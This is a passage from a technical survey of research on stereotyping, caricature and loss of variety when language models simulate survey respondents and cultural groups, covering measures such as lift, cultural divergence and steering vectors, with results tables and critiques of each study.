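Newer models still produce stereotypes in free text. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected about 650,000 short stories from 23 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4. Each prompt gave a situation, such as a job interview, and one attribute of the main character, such as being an immigrant. The model had to fill in the rest of the character's background. Native speakers translated the prompts by hand, and the researchers ran them in ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Ukrainian.

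Three other models then read each story and recorded the character's age, income, religion, profession and other attributes. The researchers looked for pairs of attributes that occurred together unusually often, using a measure called lift:

lift = P(second attribute | first attribute) / P(second attribute)

They kept a pair if the association was statistically significant and the lift was at least 2. Lift resembles the ratio that Bordalo and colleagues use, but it compares a group with all of the characters, including the group's own members. It shares the ratio's main limitation, which is that it can be high for a trait that most of the group lacks. If 20 percent of a model's nonbinary characters and 10 percent of all its characters work in the arts, the lift is 2, even though most of the nonbinary characters do something else.

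The researchers found 1,580 such associations. Many are harmless, such as linking people over 65 with being retired. A panel of 247 people in the United Kingdom rated the associations, and about 15 percent met the threshold for a harmful stereotype. Every model produced between 20 and 45 of these. All 23 models linked nonbinary people with the arts, and 12 linked Jewish people with finance. More capable models did no better on average.

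The language of the prompt changed which stereotypes appeared. About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in only one or two languages. Stories in English often portrayed Latin American immigrants as less educated, while stories linked rural life to illiteracy almost only in languages that the researchers associate with developing countries. Prompting a model in a group's language may therefore bring in local stereotypes as well as local knowledge.

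Like *CoMPosT*, *StereoTales* compares a model's output with other output from the same model, not with the population, so the associations it finds could be weaker than the real ones, equally strong, or stronger. The British raters, about 90 percent of whom were white, may also have missed stereotypes that are harmful elsewhere. The findings show that stereotypical associations are widespread, but determining whether models exaggerate the differences between groups requires data from real people.

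### Measuring whether differences grow or shrink

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, compare the differences between simulated countries with those between real ones. For each question, they average the countries' answer distributions with equal weight. They then measure how far each country is from that average, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and can't exceed 1:

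*D*(*p*, *p̄*) = *H*((*p* + *p̄*)/2) − (*H*(*p*) + *H*(*p̄*))/2

Here *p* is a country's distribution and *p̄* is the average across countries. *H*(*p*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* measures how evenly the answers are spread over the options. The mean of *D* over all countries and questions is the cultural divergence, *CD*. The final score compares the model with people:

preservation = 100% × *CD*(model) / *CD*(human)

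A score of 100 percent means that simulated countries differ from one another as much as real ones do. A lower score means they differ less, which the paper calls flattening. It calls a score above 100 percent caricature, using the word only to mean exaggeration.

The researchers tested four models (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3.5 9B, Qwen3.5 27B and Llama 2 13B) on two surveys. One consisted of six World Values Survey questions in Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States. The other was a 50-item personality test in the first two of these countries and India. They simulated 300 respondents per country with each of three methods:

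- Cultural prompting told the model that it was an average human being born and living in the country.
- A second method took a one-line description of a person, assigned it to the country and had a model expand it into a character with a name, age, experience and personality.
- The most detailed method filled in a long profile with education, income, religion, politics, personality, hobbies and more.

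Scores ranged from 184 to 501 percent with cultural prompting, from 44 to 99 percent with the expanded characters, and from 14 to 59 percent with the detailed profiles. The results for Qwen3.5 27B, the largest of the models, show why ordinary accuracy measures can hide this. Error in the table is the average divergence between a simulated country and the real one, so lower is better.

| Method | Values: error | Values: preservation | Personality: error | Personality: preservation |
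|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural prompting | 0.247 | 439% | 0.343 | 501% |
| Expanded character | 0.123 | 61% | 0.173 | 48% |
| Detailed profile | 0.085 | 27% | 0.140 | 31% |

The detailed profiles came closest to the real answers but lost most of the difference between countries. This is possible because real countries differ much less from one another on these questions than the models differ from real people. When the researchers replaced each country's human answers with the average distribution across countries, the error was only 9 percent of the models' typical error on the values survey and 2 percent on the personality test. A researcher who chose a method by its error alone could therefore pick one that gives almost the same answers for Kenya and Germany.

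The percentages make the distortions sound larger than they are, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference. When Chae and colleagues multiplied every country's real deviation from the average by 1.5, the score rose to between 231 and 254 percent. By the same rule, a score of 400 percent corresponds to differences about twice as large as the real ones, and 25 percent to differences about half as large.

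The low scores for the detailed profiles aren't good evidence that detail causes convergence. The researchers drew the attributes from a fixed list without tying them to the country, so a simulated Kenyan was as likely as a simulated German to have any given religion, income or political leaning. Real countries differ partly because their populations differ in these ways. Profiles that matched each country's population might have preserved more of the differences between countries, but the researchers didn't test any.

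The measure also ignores direction. If 60 percent of people in one country and 40 percent in another say yes, and a model reverses the figures, the score is still 100 percent. A high score means the model made the countries more different, but not necessarily in the ways that real countries differ. The average across countries can also hide exceptions. With cultural prompting, Llama 2 scored 184 percent on the values survey, but it put India closer to the six-country average than India really is.

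### When uniformity looks like exaggeration

A high score can also result from leaving out disagreement within each country. Suppose people in one country split 60 to 40 in favor of a policy and people in another split 40 to 60. The average of the two is 50 to 50, and each country's divergence from it is

*H*(0.55, 0.45) − (*H*(0.6, 0.4) + *H*(0.5, 0.5))/2 = 0.9928 − 0.9855 = 0.0073

Now suppose a model gives every simulated person the majority answer of their country. The first country becomes 100 to 0 and the second 0 to 100. The average is still 50 to 50, but each country's divergence from it is

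*H*(0.75, 0.25) − (*H*(1, 0) + *H*(0.5, 0.5))/2 = 0.8113 − 0.5 = 0.3113

The model has the majority view right in both countries, but the measured divergence is about 43 times as large, for a preservation score of around 4,300 percent. The gap between the countries has widened from 20 points to 100 because the model dropped the minority view in each.

On a rating scale, the score can rise even if the gap between the averages stays the same. In the earlier example, ratings ran from 3 to 7 in country A and from 4 to 8 in country B, for averages of 5 and 6. If a model gave everyone in A a 5 and everyone in B a 6, both averages would be right, but the divergence would rise from 0.062 to 0.311, for a score of 500 percent. That is about the same as the highest score for cultural prompting, but here it comes entirely from the uniform ratings within each country.

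Something similar may have contributed to the real scores. With cultural prompting, the model received the same instruction, describing an average human being, for all 300 simulated people in a country. The other two methods gave each simulated person a different background. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to report both the gaps between countries' averages and the spread of answers within each country.

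The same ambiguity affects *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), which measures how much group membership explains the variation in people's answers. In World Values Survey simulations by two Claude models and the larger of the Llama models tested, country explained significantly more of the variation than it does among real people for nearly all of 32 combinations of question and country. The paper calls the simulated population a caricature and reports a similar pattern for political views in American polls.

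But a group's share of the variation can rise because the groups move apart or because their members become more alike. Among the ten people in A and B, country accounts for 11 percent of the variance. If the averages stayed at 5 and 6 but the variance within each country fell from 2 to 0.25, country would account for 50 percent.

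## Uniformity within a group

A model can make the members of a group too alike in three ways. Suppose 100 people in a town rate their trust in the police from 1 to 10. Forty-five answer 2, fifteen answer 5 and forty answer 9. A model that answers 5 for everyone is close to the average of 5.25, but only 15 people gave that answer. A model that answers 2 for everyone gives the most common answer but leaves out the other 55 people. Another model might match all three counts exactly but have every distrustful person tell the same story about a traffic stop.

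Comparing the full distributions of answers would reveal the uniform ratings, but a researcher would notice the repeated traffic stop only by reading many explanations side by side.

### How training can narrow the answers

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a text. It gives each possible word a probability, and the training penalty, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* that this penalty rewards likely text and so discourages a wide range of answers. Ziaei (2026) argues in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* that the penalty leads the model to the average answer for a given profile.

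Neither conclusion follows from the penalty alone, because a model minimizes its average penalty by reproducing the split in a group's texts. If 60 percent of the texts say yes and 40 percent say no, a model that gives yes a probability of 60 percent has an average penalty of 0.67, while one that gives yes 95 percent has an average penalty of 1.23. The average would be the best answer if the penalty were squared error, which text prediction doesn't use.

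Prediction can still narrow the range of answers in other ways. Researchers often make the model output its most likely word every time, which turns a 60-40 split between two answers into 100-0 and favors the most common plot in a story. People also often describe groups in general terms, so the training text may contain the average or the stock example more often than the range of individual views.

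Developers then train the model on example answers to instructions, and usually on ratings of its own answers. A moderate answer may offend the fewest raters, which would push the model toward the average view. If most raters prefer one view, the model gets the highest average rating by always giving it. Raters judge one conversation at a time, so they can't penalize a model for telling thousands of other people the same story.

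One of Ziaei's experiments shows how a reward can make a model's answers more uniform even when the reward's designer wants variety. The experiment rewarded a small Qwen model for each survey answer according to how common that answer was among real respondents in the same country. If 60 percent of respondents said yes and 40 percent said no, yes would score 1 point and no 0.67, so the model would score highest by always answering yes. Training reduced the standard deviation of the model's answers from 73 percent of the human figure to 21 percent.

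### Comparing models with members and outsiders

In a 2025 journal study, Wang and her coauthors tested four models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, a small Llama 2 model and an "uncensored" model. They covered 16 American identities defined by race, gender, age and disability, and recruited 3,200 people for comparison. Some of these people wrote as members of a group, while others imagined being a member. They told each model to speak from the perspective of someone with a given identity. Most questions asked for free text, for example about immigration or what it is like to be a woman in American society, and they collected 100 responses per group from each source.

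Researchers expected language models answering as a member of a group to sound like outsiders imitating that group, because text rarely identifies its author's race or gender, and when it does name a group, an outsider may well have written it. For a question about life in America, they ran 24 comparisons per identity, using six measures of similarity on each of four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own accounts in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

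The effect was much weaker in white people's answers to political questions, and the researchers didn't find it when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive. Replacing "Black man" or "Black woman" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the text closer to what members of the group wrote, but names helped less for white men and women.

Wang and colleagues found uniformity far more consistently than they found models sounding like outsiders. The two faults are separate, since a model could imitate many different outsiders. On nearly every measure, all four models' responses varied less than people's. When the researchers sorted the responses into five options, 100 responses from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. The models' nonbinary characters often described the same difficulty, having their pronouns ignored, whereas one real participant used both "he"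 and "they" and another wrote about disputes over who qualifies as nonbinary.

The researchers also raised GPT-4's temperature, which makes less likely words more common. Its word sequences became as varied as people's only at a temperature of 1.4, when the text became nonsense, and its range of meanings was still narrower.

These results fit the text-prediction explanation but don't establish it, because all four models had further training. The developers of the uncensored model removed moralizing answers from its training data, and its responses were still too uniform, so those answers can't be the whole cause. Wang and colleagues make no claim about models trained in other ways, such as on human feedback from the start.

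### Newer models

Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, tested six more recent models, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played a European American, a Mexican or a Chilean and rated from 1 to 6 how strongly it would express emotions such as pride or guilt in everyday situations. The researchers asked every question 190 times and calculated the effective number of answers:

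*N* = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

where *p* is the share of responses at each point on the scale. If the responses divide equally between two points, *N* is 2, and if they divide equally among all six, it is 6. The models averaged 2.8 for the American and 3.2 to 3.3 for the other two, compared with 4.9 to 5.3 for real people. Raising the temperature made no significant difference for most models. It made Qwen 3's answers more varied, but they then matched the human pattern less well.

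Part of this gap comes from the design, because the 190 requests described no individual differences. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave the models much more detail, describing each of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries by 31 attributes, including 21 personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each person. The researchers measured how much of the variance they could predict from the profiles, both in the models' answers and in the respondents' own. The table gives all figures as shares of the human variance.

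| Variance | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable from the profile | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not predictable from the profile | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

People who share a profile disagree about most things, but the models' versions of them mostly agree. A check of overall variety would find little wrong with Gemini, because its total variation is not far below the human total. When the researchers asked GPT-5-mini the same questions three times for 1,000 of the profiles, its answers varied only 12 percent as much as people's answers vary beyond what their profiles predict.

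The models sometimes gave the most common answer for nearly all the people they simulated. GPT-5-mini described 88.6 percent of the simulated Europeans as "quite interested" in politics. On other questions, such as whether children should learn obedience, both models' answers varied more than real people's, because the models gave too much weight to related values in the profile.

### Profiles and the center of the group

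Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, asked whether a demographic profile helps a model represent the individual user or only the user's group. They used 1,000 World Values Survey respondents and 55 questions, five from each of 11 topics. Seven models answered the questions first without a profile and then with one listing the respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status.

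To measure the match, they correlated the model's 55 answers with the respondent's own and averaged the result over all respondents. To measure the pull toward the group, they computed each group's center, which is the median human answer to every question. They then counted the respondents for whom

distance(model's answers, center) < distance(person's own answers, center)

If each person were compared with another person picked at random from the same group, the other person would be more typical of the group about 50 percent of the time. A rate well above 50 percent for the model's versions of people means that they tend to be more typical of the group than the people themselves.

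A model could get a high rate without using the profile, for example by giving everyone the same bland answers. The researchers therefore shuffled the group labels 10,000 times for each attribute and recalculated the rate each time. A model passed the test on an attribute if its real rate exceeded 95 percent of the shuffled rates.

| Model | Match, no profile | Match, profile | Pulled toward center, profile | Attributes passed | Pulled toward center, conversation |
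|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0% | 1 of 6 | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% | 6 of 6 | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% | 3 of 6 | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% | 6 of 6 | 71.7% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 66.9% | 6 of 6 | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8% | 6 of 6 | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% | 6 of 6 | 32.4% |

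The profile improved the match for five models, and the same five passed the test on every attribute. Those five placed 55 to 83 percent of users closer to their group's center than the users really were. Llama 3.1 70B's 55.3 percent is barely outside the range of 45 to 55 percent that the researchers estimated for real people, so the evidence is much stronger for the other four. In both the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model had the higher rate.

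The rate measures how many people the model moved, not how far it moved them. If answers to the 55 questions were independent and followed bell curves, a model whose answers were always 8 percent closer to the center than a typical person's would already score about 78 percent. But other measures show the same tendency. Variety within groups was below the human level in six of the seven models, and the distances between groups were too large in five. At least four models therefore had both faults, and so caricatured the groups.

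Zhong and colleagues conclude that the better match came from compressing people toward their groups, not from modeling them as individuals. The shuffling test shows that the models used the group labels. But the profile contained only those labels, so the models had no information about how a respondent differed from others with the same attributes.

### Replacing the profile with a conversation

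The last column of the table comes from a version in which the model read a conversation instead of a profile. GPT-5 played the user and asked for career or investment advice, mentioning the respondent's attributes along the way. In one conversation, a 57-year-old clerk in Serbia asks which short courses would raise his pay. After reading the conversation, the model answered the survey questions as the user.

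The share of users pulled toward the center fell in all seven models, from 80.8 to 32.4 percent for GPT-5.1. But the match with individual respondents also got worse. GPT-5.1 had scored 0.613 with the profile and 0.584 with no information, but scored only 0.539 after the career conversations and 0.574 after the investment ones. Its answers had moved away from the group without moving closer to the person. That isn't surprising, since GPT-5 wrote the user's side from the profile and the conversations contained little about the respondent's own values.

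The researchers also used 80 real conversations between people and chatbots. When the models read a conversation instead of a profile, the average distance from the group's center rose from 1.78 to 1.98 for GPT-5.1, from 1.83 to 2.07 for Qwen2.5 72B and from 1.97 to 2.28 for DeepSeek-V3. For Llama 3.1 70B it rose from 2.19 to 2.23, which could be chance. These results make it unlikely that the effect came only from how GPT-5 played users. But the check didn't measure agreement with the speaker, so it can't show that the models represented these people any better.

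The rate also depended on the length of the conversation. In a test on 200 of the career conversations, GPT-5.1's rate was 85 percent after one exchange, 81 percent after three and 24 percent after all five. The user's first message already contained most of the demographic words, so removing them from a list wasn't enough to weaken their effect. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell more gradually, and Qwen2.5 72B's stayed above 70 percent throughout.

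Group membership may also affect a model's responses less when the model has to infer it from a conversation. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared how cues about Black and white users changed models' responses. When the cue was a past conversation, the changes for the two groups correlated at about 0.99, so the models hardly distinguished between the groups. When the cue was an explicit description, the correlation was about 0.89.

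### The best guess and the simulated population

A defender of these models could argue that they answer as a good forecaster would, since the average answer of people with a given profile is the best single guess when the model has no other information. A model that always gave the group's central answer would score nearly 100 percent on the measure in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, so a high score may only show that the model guesses well.

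This defense is sound for a prediction about one person. Suppose ten people share a profile and answer a question 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The answers have a mean of 6 and a variance of 6. If a model guesses 6 for each person, its average squared error is 6, the lowest possible when it makes the same guess for everyone. If it instead picks one of the ten answers at random for each person, its average squared error is 12, because the variance of the random picks adds to the variance among the people.

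But a researcher who simulates a population may want to know what share of people would answer 8 or more. Among the ten people, 30 percent would. None of the ten best guesses is that high, while random picks give 30 percent on average. To simulate a population, a model therefore needs to draw each profile's answer from the whole range for that profile.

Ordinary statistical methods lose variety in the same way. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a Taiwanese election survey to predict people's answers to 14 questions. Predictions from a regression that used only demographics had 38 percent of the standard deviation of people's actual answers. A more flexible method that also used each person's answers to 28 other questions kept 72 percent, and three language models given the same information kept 67 to 85 percent. Some uniformity therefore results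 from asking for a best guess, whether or not a language model makes it.

Forecasting alone does not explain the models' answers for the Europeans. If a profile predicts 19.2 percent of the variance in human answers, the best guesses should have 19.2 percent of the human variance, or 44 percent of the standard deviation. The variance explained by the profile was 3.2 times that amount in Gemini's answers and 2.4 times in GPT-5-mini's. The models left out most of the disagreement among people with the same profile, as a forecaster would, but they also made answers depend on the profile much more than people's answers do.

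One reason for this uniformity is that the models relied heavily on whichever attribute sounded most like the question. Their answers about climate change, for example, followed how much the person valued nature. Personal values accounted for 37 percent of what the profile predicted in people's answers, compared with 53 percent in Gemini's and 70 percent in GPT-5-mini's. The models' answers correlated fairly well with the expected answer for a profile, averaging 0.59 and 0.55, but their correlations with the actual person's answers were only 0.28 and 0.26. Suchecki and Florès conclude that simulated respondents can help compare broad segments of a population but not study differences within a segment.

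### Variety lost after pretraining

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* measures when the variety in a group's answers disappears. Ziaei gave models roughly 60-word descriptions of World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries, then asked six questions that the descriptions didn't cover. The descriptions included the respondents' values, trust in others and religion. For each country and question, the retained spread is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the respondents' answers. A retained spread of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as the real ones.

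Ziaei followed one model through its training, starting with Llama 3.1 70B, which had learned only to predict text. The research institute AI2 turned that model into Tulu 3 in three stages, and Ziaei finally trained the version from the preference stage on survey answers. The study's Western countries are Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, and its non-Western countries are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

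| Stage | Correct answers | Spread, all | Spread, Western | Spread, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Example answers | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Preferences between answers | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Rewards for checkable tasks | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference stage plus survey training | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Training the model on example answers removed half the spread, and the preference training that followed slightly restored it. Pleasing raters therefore can't be the main cause, at least in this model. Example answers may narrow a model because they usually show one good reply to a question, not the range that different people would give.

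Some of the original model's variety was unrealistic. Its answers varied more than people's, and it was right slightly less often than a rule that always picks the most common answer to each question (52.6 percent). *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) likewise found that models without instruction training gave many more invalid answers and were easily disrupted, while models with it varied less than people. Undoing later training doesn't reliably help either. When Ku and colleagues removed the training that makes models refuse requests from three models, the effects differed sharply between model families.

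Newer commercial models also lost spread in Ziaei's test. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.65, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.60 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.87, though Gemini was right only 43 percent of the time. All of them answered with their most likely word, which could have reduced variety, but letting the survey-trained Tulu model also choose less likely words changed only 3.7 percent of its answers and raised its score from 0.50 to 0.51.

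One survey question was whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The survey-trained model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. Most people would want an assistant to answer 1 when giving its own view, but using that answer to simulate Kenyan opinion hides a problem that a researcher or an aid organization would need to know about.

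The loss was greatest outside the West. The survey-trained model kept 70 to 87 percent of the spread in each Western country but only 16 percent in Ethiopia and 11 percent in Nigeria. The best-guess defense can't explain these figures. Ziaei estimated that perfect guesses from the descriptions would keep about 38 percent of the spread in Ethiopia and 31 percent in Nigeria, so the model failed to reproduce differences that the descriptions revealed. In Western countries, it kept about twice as much of the spread as perfect guesses would.

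The extreme figure for Nigeria comes from a model with extra survey training, but the table shows a wide gap before that step. Ziaei suggests that the original training text contains less from these populations but didn't measure this. But Qwen 3.5 9B showed almost no gap between the two sets of countries, and the six models that Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested on emotions were most uniform when they played Americans.

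## Prompts compared with internal steering vectors

Most of the evidence of uniformity comes from models steered with prompts. A steering vector might avoid the problem, because the model never reads the name of a country and so has less reason to make its answer conspicuously national. The most direct test is *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. Its 2026 version concludes that vectors lead to more varied and less stereotyped stories than naming the country does. But the vectors also made the model's answers less local, so some of the improvement may come from weaker steering.

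### How much local knowledge each method brings out

Veselovsky and colleagues worked in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, and matched each language with one country. They measured localization with two-option questions, such as whether the user's name is more likely to be Sergey or Bill, or whether the most common alcoholic drink "around here" is rakı or whiskey. The table gives the share of Gemma 2 9B's answers that fitted the country.

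| Questions | Language only | Vector added | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.55 | 0.68–0.77 | 0.91 |
| Cities | 0.47 | 0.74–0.90 | 1.00 |
| Customs, food and laws | 0.48 | 0.58–0.62 | 0.84 |
| An existing culture benchmark | 0.74 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.88 |

Given only the language, the model did about as well as a coin toss on the first three sets. The vectors helped on all four sets, but naming the country always helped more. The ranges cover three vectors: one made from English prompts, one from translated prompts and one from the name questions alone. On the other three sets, the vector made from the name questions worked at least as well as the vectors made from all the questions, so it must represent something broader than names.

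A vector could do well on these questions by steering the model away from the American option, without representing Turkey or France. The researchers therefore repeated the test with five options, one from each country. The Turkish vector raised the share of correct answers from 0.29 to 0.53, while naming Turkey in the prompt raised it to 0.84. The French vector raised the share only from 0.23 to 0.31, compared with 0.86 when the prompt named France.

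For each country, they also averaged the other countries' vectors into a "universal" vector and added it to prompts in that country's language. For France, this did almost as well as the French vector (0.29), and for Russia it did slightly better than the Russian one (0.57 against 0.54). A vector made without any Russian prompts can't encode what Russians are like. It probably pushes the model to answer for whatever culture it associates with the language of the prompt, in which case any stereotypes come from the model's own associations. For Turkey, Bangladesh and the United States, the country's own vector clearly outperformed the universal one.

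### Similarity and stereotypes in open-ended writing

The researchers then gave the models 24 open-ended prompts. Many were requests for a story, such as one about a boy and his kite, but others were for a recipe or an explanation of photosynthesis for a five-year-old. The researchers collected 30 answers to each prompt in each language. They used an OpenAI model to convert every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated the average cosine similarity between the lists. A higher average means the answers are more alike.

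Naming the country in the prompt raised the average similarity of the texts in all five models tested. The average rose from 0.337 to 0.368 in Gemma 2 9B, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 in GPT-4o, an increase close to the margin of error. GPT-4o's English texts became no more alike. In Gemma 2 9B, adding a steering vector instead produced less similar texts than naming the country did in all five languages.

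Some increase in similarity is unavoidable. Thirty kite stories set in Turkey will share Turkish names and places, even if they otherwise differ as much as stories by thirty Turkish writers would. The study includes no human-written stories, so it can show which method gives more varied output but not which comes closer to the variety among human writers.

To measure stereotyping, the researchers had GPT-4o compare pairs of texts, one of which came from a prompt that named the country. GPT-4o picked the text that relied more on clichés about the culture, or called a tie. It also judged which text was more faithful to the culture. Each score below is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o picked that kind of text.

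| Language | Stereotyped: language only | Stereotyped: country named | Stereotyped: vector | Faithful: country named | Faithful: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| English | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| French | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Russian | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The vector produced lower stereotype scores than naming the country in every language except French, and higher faithfulness scores in every language except Turkish. But the margins of error are wide, and the two methods' stereotype scores differ by more than their margins only in English. The vector also produced more stereotyped texts than no steering did in all five languages. When the researchers write that steering reduces stereotypes, they mean compared with naming the country.

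Unsteered text gets stereotype scores close to zero because a story with nothing Turkish in it can't contain clichés about Turkey. The score therefore depends partly on how much local content a text has, which would favor the weaker method. A judge that reads two texts at a time also can't detect that many of the 30 stories use the same symbol.

### A better method or a weaker push

If vectors are just a weaker way of naming the country, they should bring a similar share of the benefit and of the cost. In Turkish, naming the country raised localization on the two-option questions from 0.559 to 0.919, and the vector raised it to 0.704. The vector's share of the gain is

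(0.704 − 0.559) / (0.919 − 0.559) = 40 percent

Naming Turkey also raised the similarity between texts, from 0.396 to 0.434. The vector raised it to 0.411, or 39 percent as much as naming the country did. The same calculation for all five languages gives a mixed result.

| Language and country | Share of the localization gain | Share of the similarity increase |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali, Bangladesh | 61% | −24% |
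| English, United States | 48% | 2% |
| French, France | 30% | 33% |
| Russian, Russia | 65% | 38% |
| Turkish, Turkey | 40% | 39% |

In French and Turkish, the vector's effect looks like that of a weaker prompt. In the other three languages, the vector localized the answers with less loss of variety than a proportionally weaker prompt would have caused. The Bengali texts were slightly more varied with the vector than without it.

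These shares are rough because the similarity scores have standard errors of 0.005 to 0.009, which gives each share in the last column a standard error of more than 20 percentage points. The English result is especially uncertain because the paper gives two figures for similarity with the country named, 0.339 and 0.297. If the lower figure is correct, naming the United States hardly made the texts more alike, so there was almost no increase that using the vector could avoid.

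The two columns also use different layers. The researchers used each country's best layer for the localization scores, but always used layer 25 for the open-ended texts. The layers match only for Bangladesh and France, whose results point in opposite directions. For the other three countries, the localization gain at layer 25 may be smaller than in the table, which would make the vectors look worse.

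*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* has two abstracts that describe the result differently. The one in the paper says that steered responses "retain the diversity of implicit prompting", while the one on the paper's web page stresses "a fundamental trade-off between localization accuracy and output diversity". The French and Turkish figures fit a trade-off, but the Bengali figures don't.

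A real difference between the methods is plausible. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that a vector disturbs the model less because they add it at a late layer and only while the model is writing, whereas a sentence in the prompt affects everything the model does. The sentence may also change what the request seems to mean. Someone who mentions living in Turkey before asking for a kite story appears to want Turkey in the story. The model's American recipe fits this explanation, since its opening includes the phrase "something distinctly American, but with a little southern twist".

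### What a test at equal localization would need

To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to compare texts that are equally local. They could do so by weakening the prompt, as Veselovsky and colleagues did in one experiment when they replaced the sentence about where the user lives with a single word from the culture, such as baklava or lira. For Gemma 2 9B in Turkish, the distance to the score with the country named then fell from 0.38 to 0.21. The single word therefore produced about 45 percent of the localization gain, close to the vector's 40 percent.

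They did not collect open-ended texts with these one-word prompts. If such texts were as varied and free of clichés as the vector's, the vector would have no advantage beyond being weaker. If the prompted texts resembled one another more than the vector's do, the advantage would be real, at least for Turkish. A full test would use several strengths of both methods, because similarity may not rise linearly with strength. Most of the increase might come only when the model already localizes nearly everything.

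The test would also have to measure localization in the stories themselves. Choosing Sergey over Bill doesn't show how Russian a bedtime story is. Faithfulness scores can't replace this measure, because the researchers instructed the judge to reward accuracy, respect and attention to differences within the culture. A text could score higher by being less local but more careful. Readers from the country would be better judges of both localization and stereotypes. The researchers acknowledge relying on similarity scores and a model as judge, and call for a study with people from these cultures.

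The vectors also lowered Gemma 2 9B's score by 2 to 4 percentage points on a general-knowledge exam and by 8 to 11 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Of the 24 TruthfulQA questions about stereotypes, the unsteered model answered 20 correctly and the steered models answered 15 to 18. The sample is small, but it doesn't suggest that steering makes a model less prone to stereotypes in general. Even the American vector lowered the scores, so strong steering in any direction may make a model less accurate. The researchers don't report these tests for prompts that name the country.

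### Vectors made of readable features

The numbers in an ordinary steering vector don't reveal what the vector will add to a text. The vectors that Khanuja and colleagues made from the features of a sparse autoencoder are easier to inspect. This network converts a hidden state *x* into a much longer list of features *z*, then tries to rebuild the hidden state from it:

*z* = σ(*xW*ₑ + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *zW*_d + *b*_d

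Here *W* and *b* are numbers the network learns, and *x̂* is the rebuilt hidden state. Training pushes *x̂* close to *x* while keeping most features at zero. Each feature then tends to respond to one recognizable thing, although a single number in the hidden state usually helps represent many. The second equation also gives each feature a fixed direction in the hidden state, and researchers use these directions to turn chosen features back into a steering vector.

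A feature's label does not fully describe what the feature does. According to *Steering LLMs?* (2026), the list of features is not guaranteed to be exhaustive. In a test of cultural reasoning, *The Culture Within* (2026) found that features predicted a model's response far better than they controlled it.

Khanuja and colleagues started from about 200 sentences for each of 22 countries. For every sentence, they recorded the highest value each feature reached. They then ranked the features by mutual information, which measures how much a feature reveals about which country a sentence describes:

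*I*(*A*; *C*) = Σ *P*(*a*, *c*) log₂ [*P*(*a*, *c*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*c*))]

where *a* is the feature's value and *c* the country. They kept only the most informative features. They called the average of these over a country's sentences its prototype, and subtracted the other countries' average to get the vector.

The ranking favors distinctive traits even before the subtraction does. In an invented example with two countries and equally many sentences about each, a feature for kite festivals is active in 40 percent of the sentences about the first country and none of those about the second. Its mutual information is 0.236, while a feature for bread, active in 90 percent and 80 percent of the sentences respectively, scores 0.014. The researchers could easily discard the bread feature, although bread appears in more than twice as many sentences about the first country as kite festivals do.

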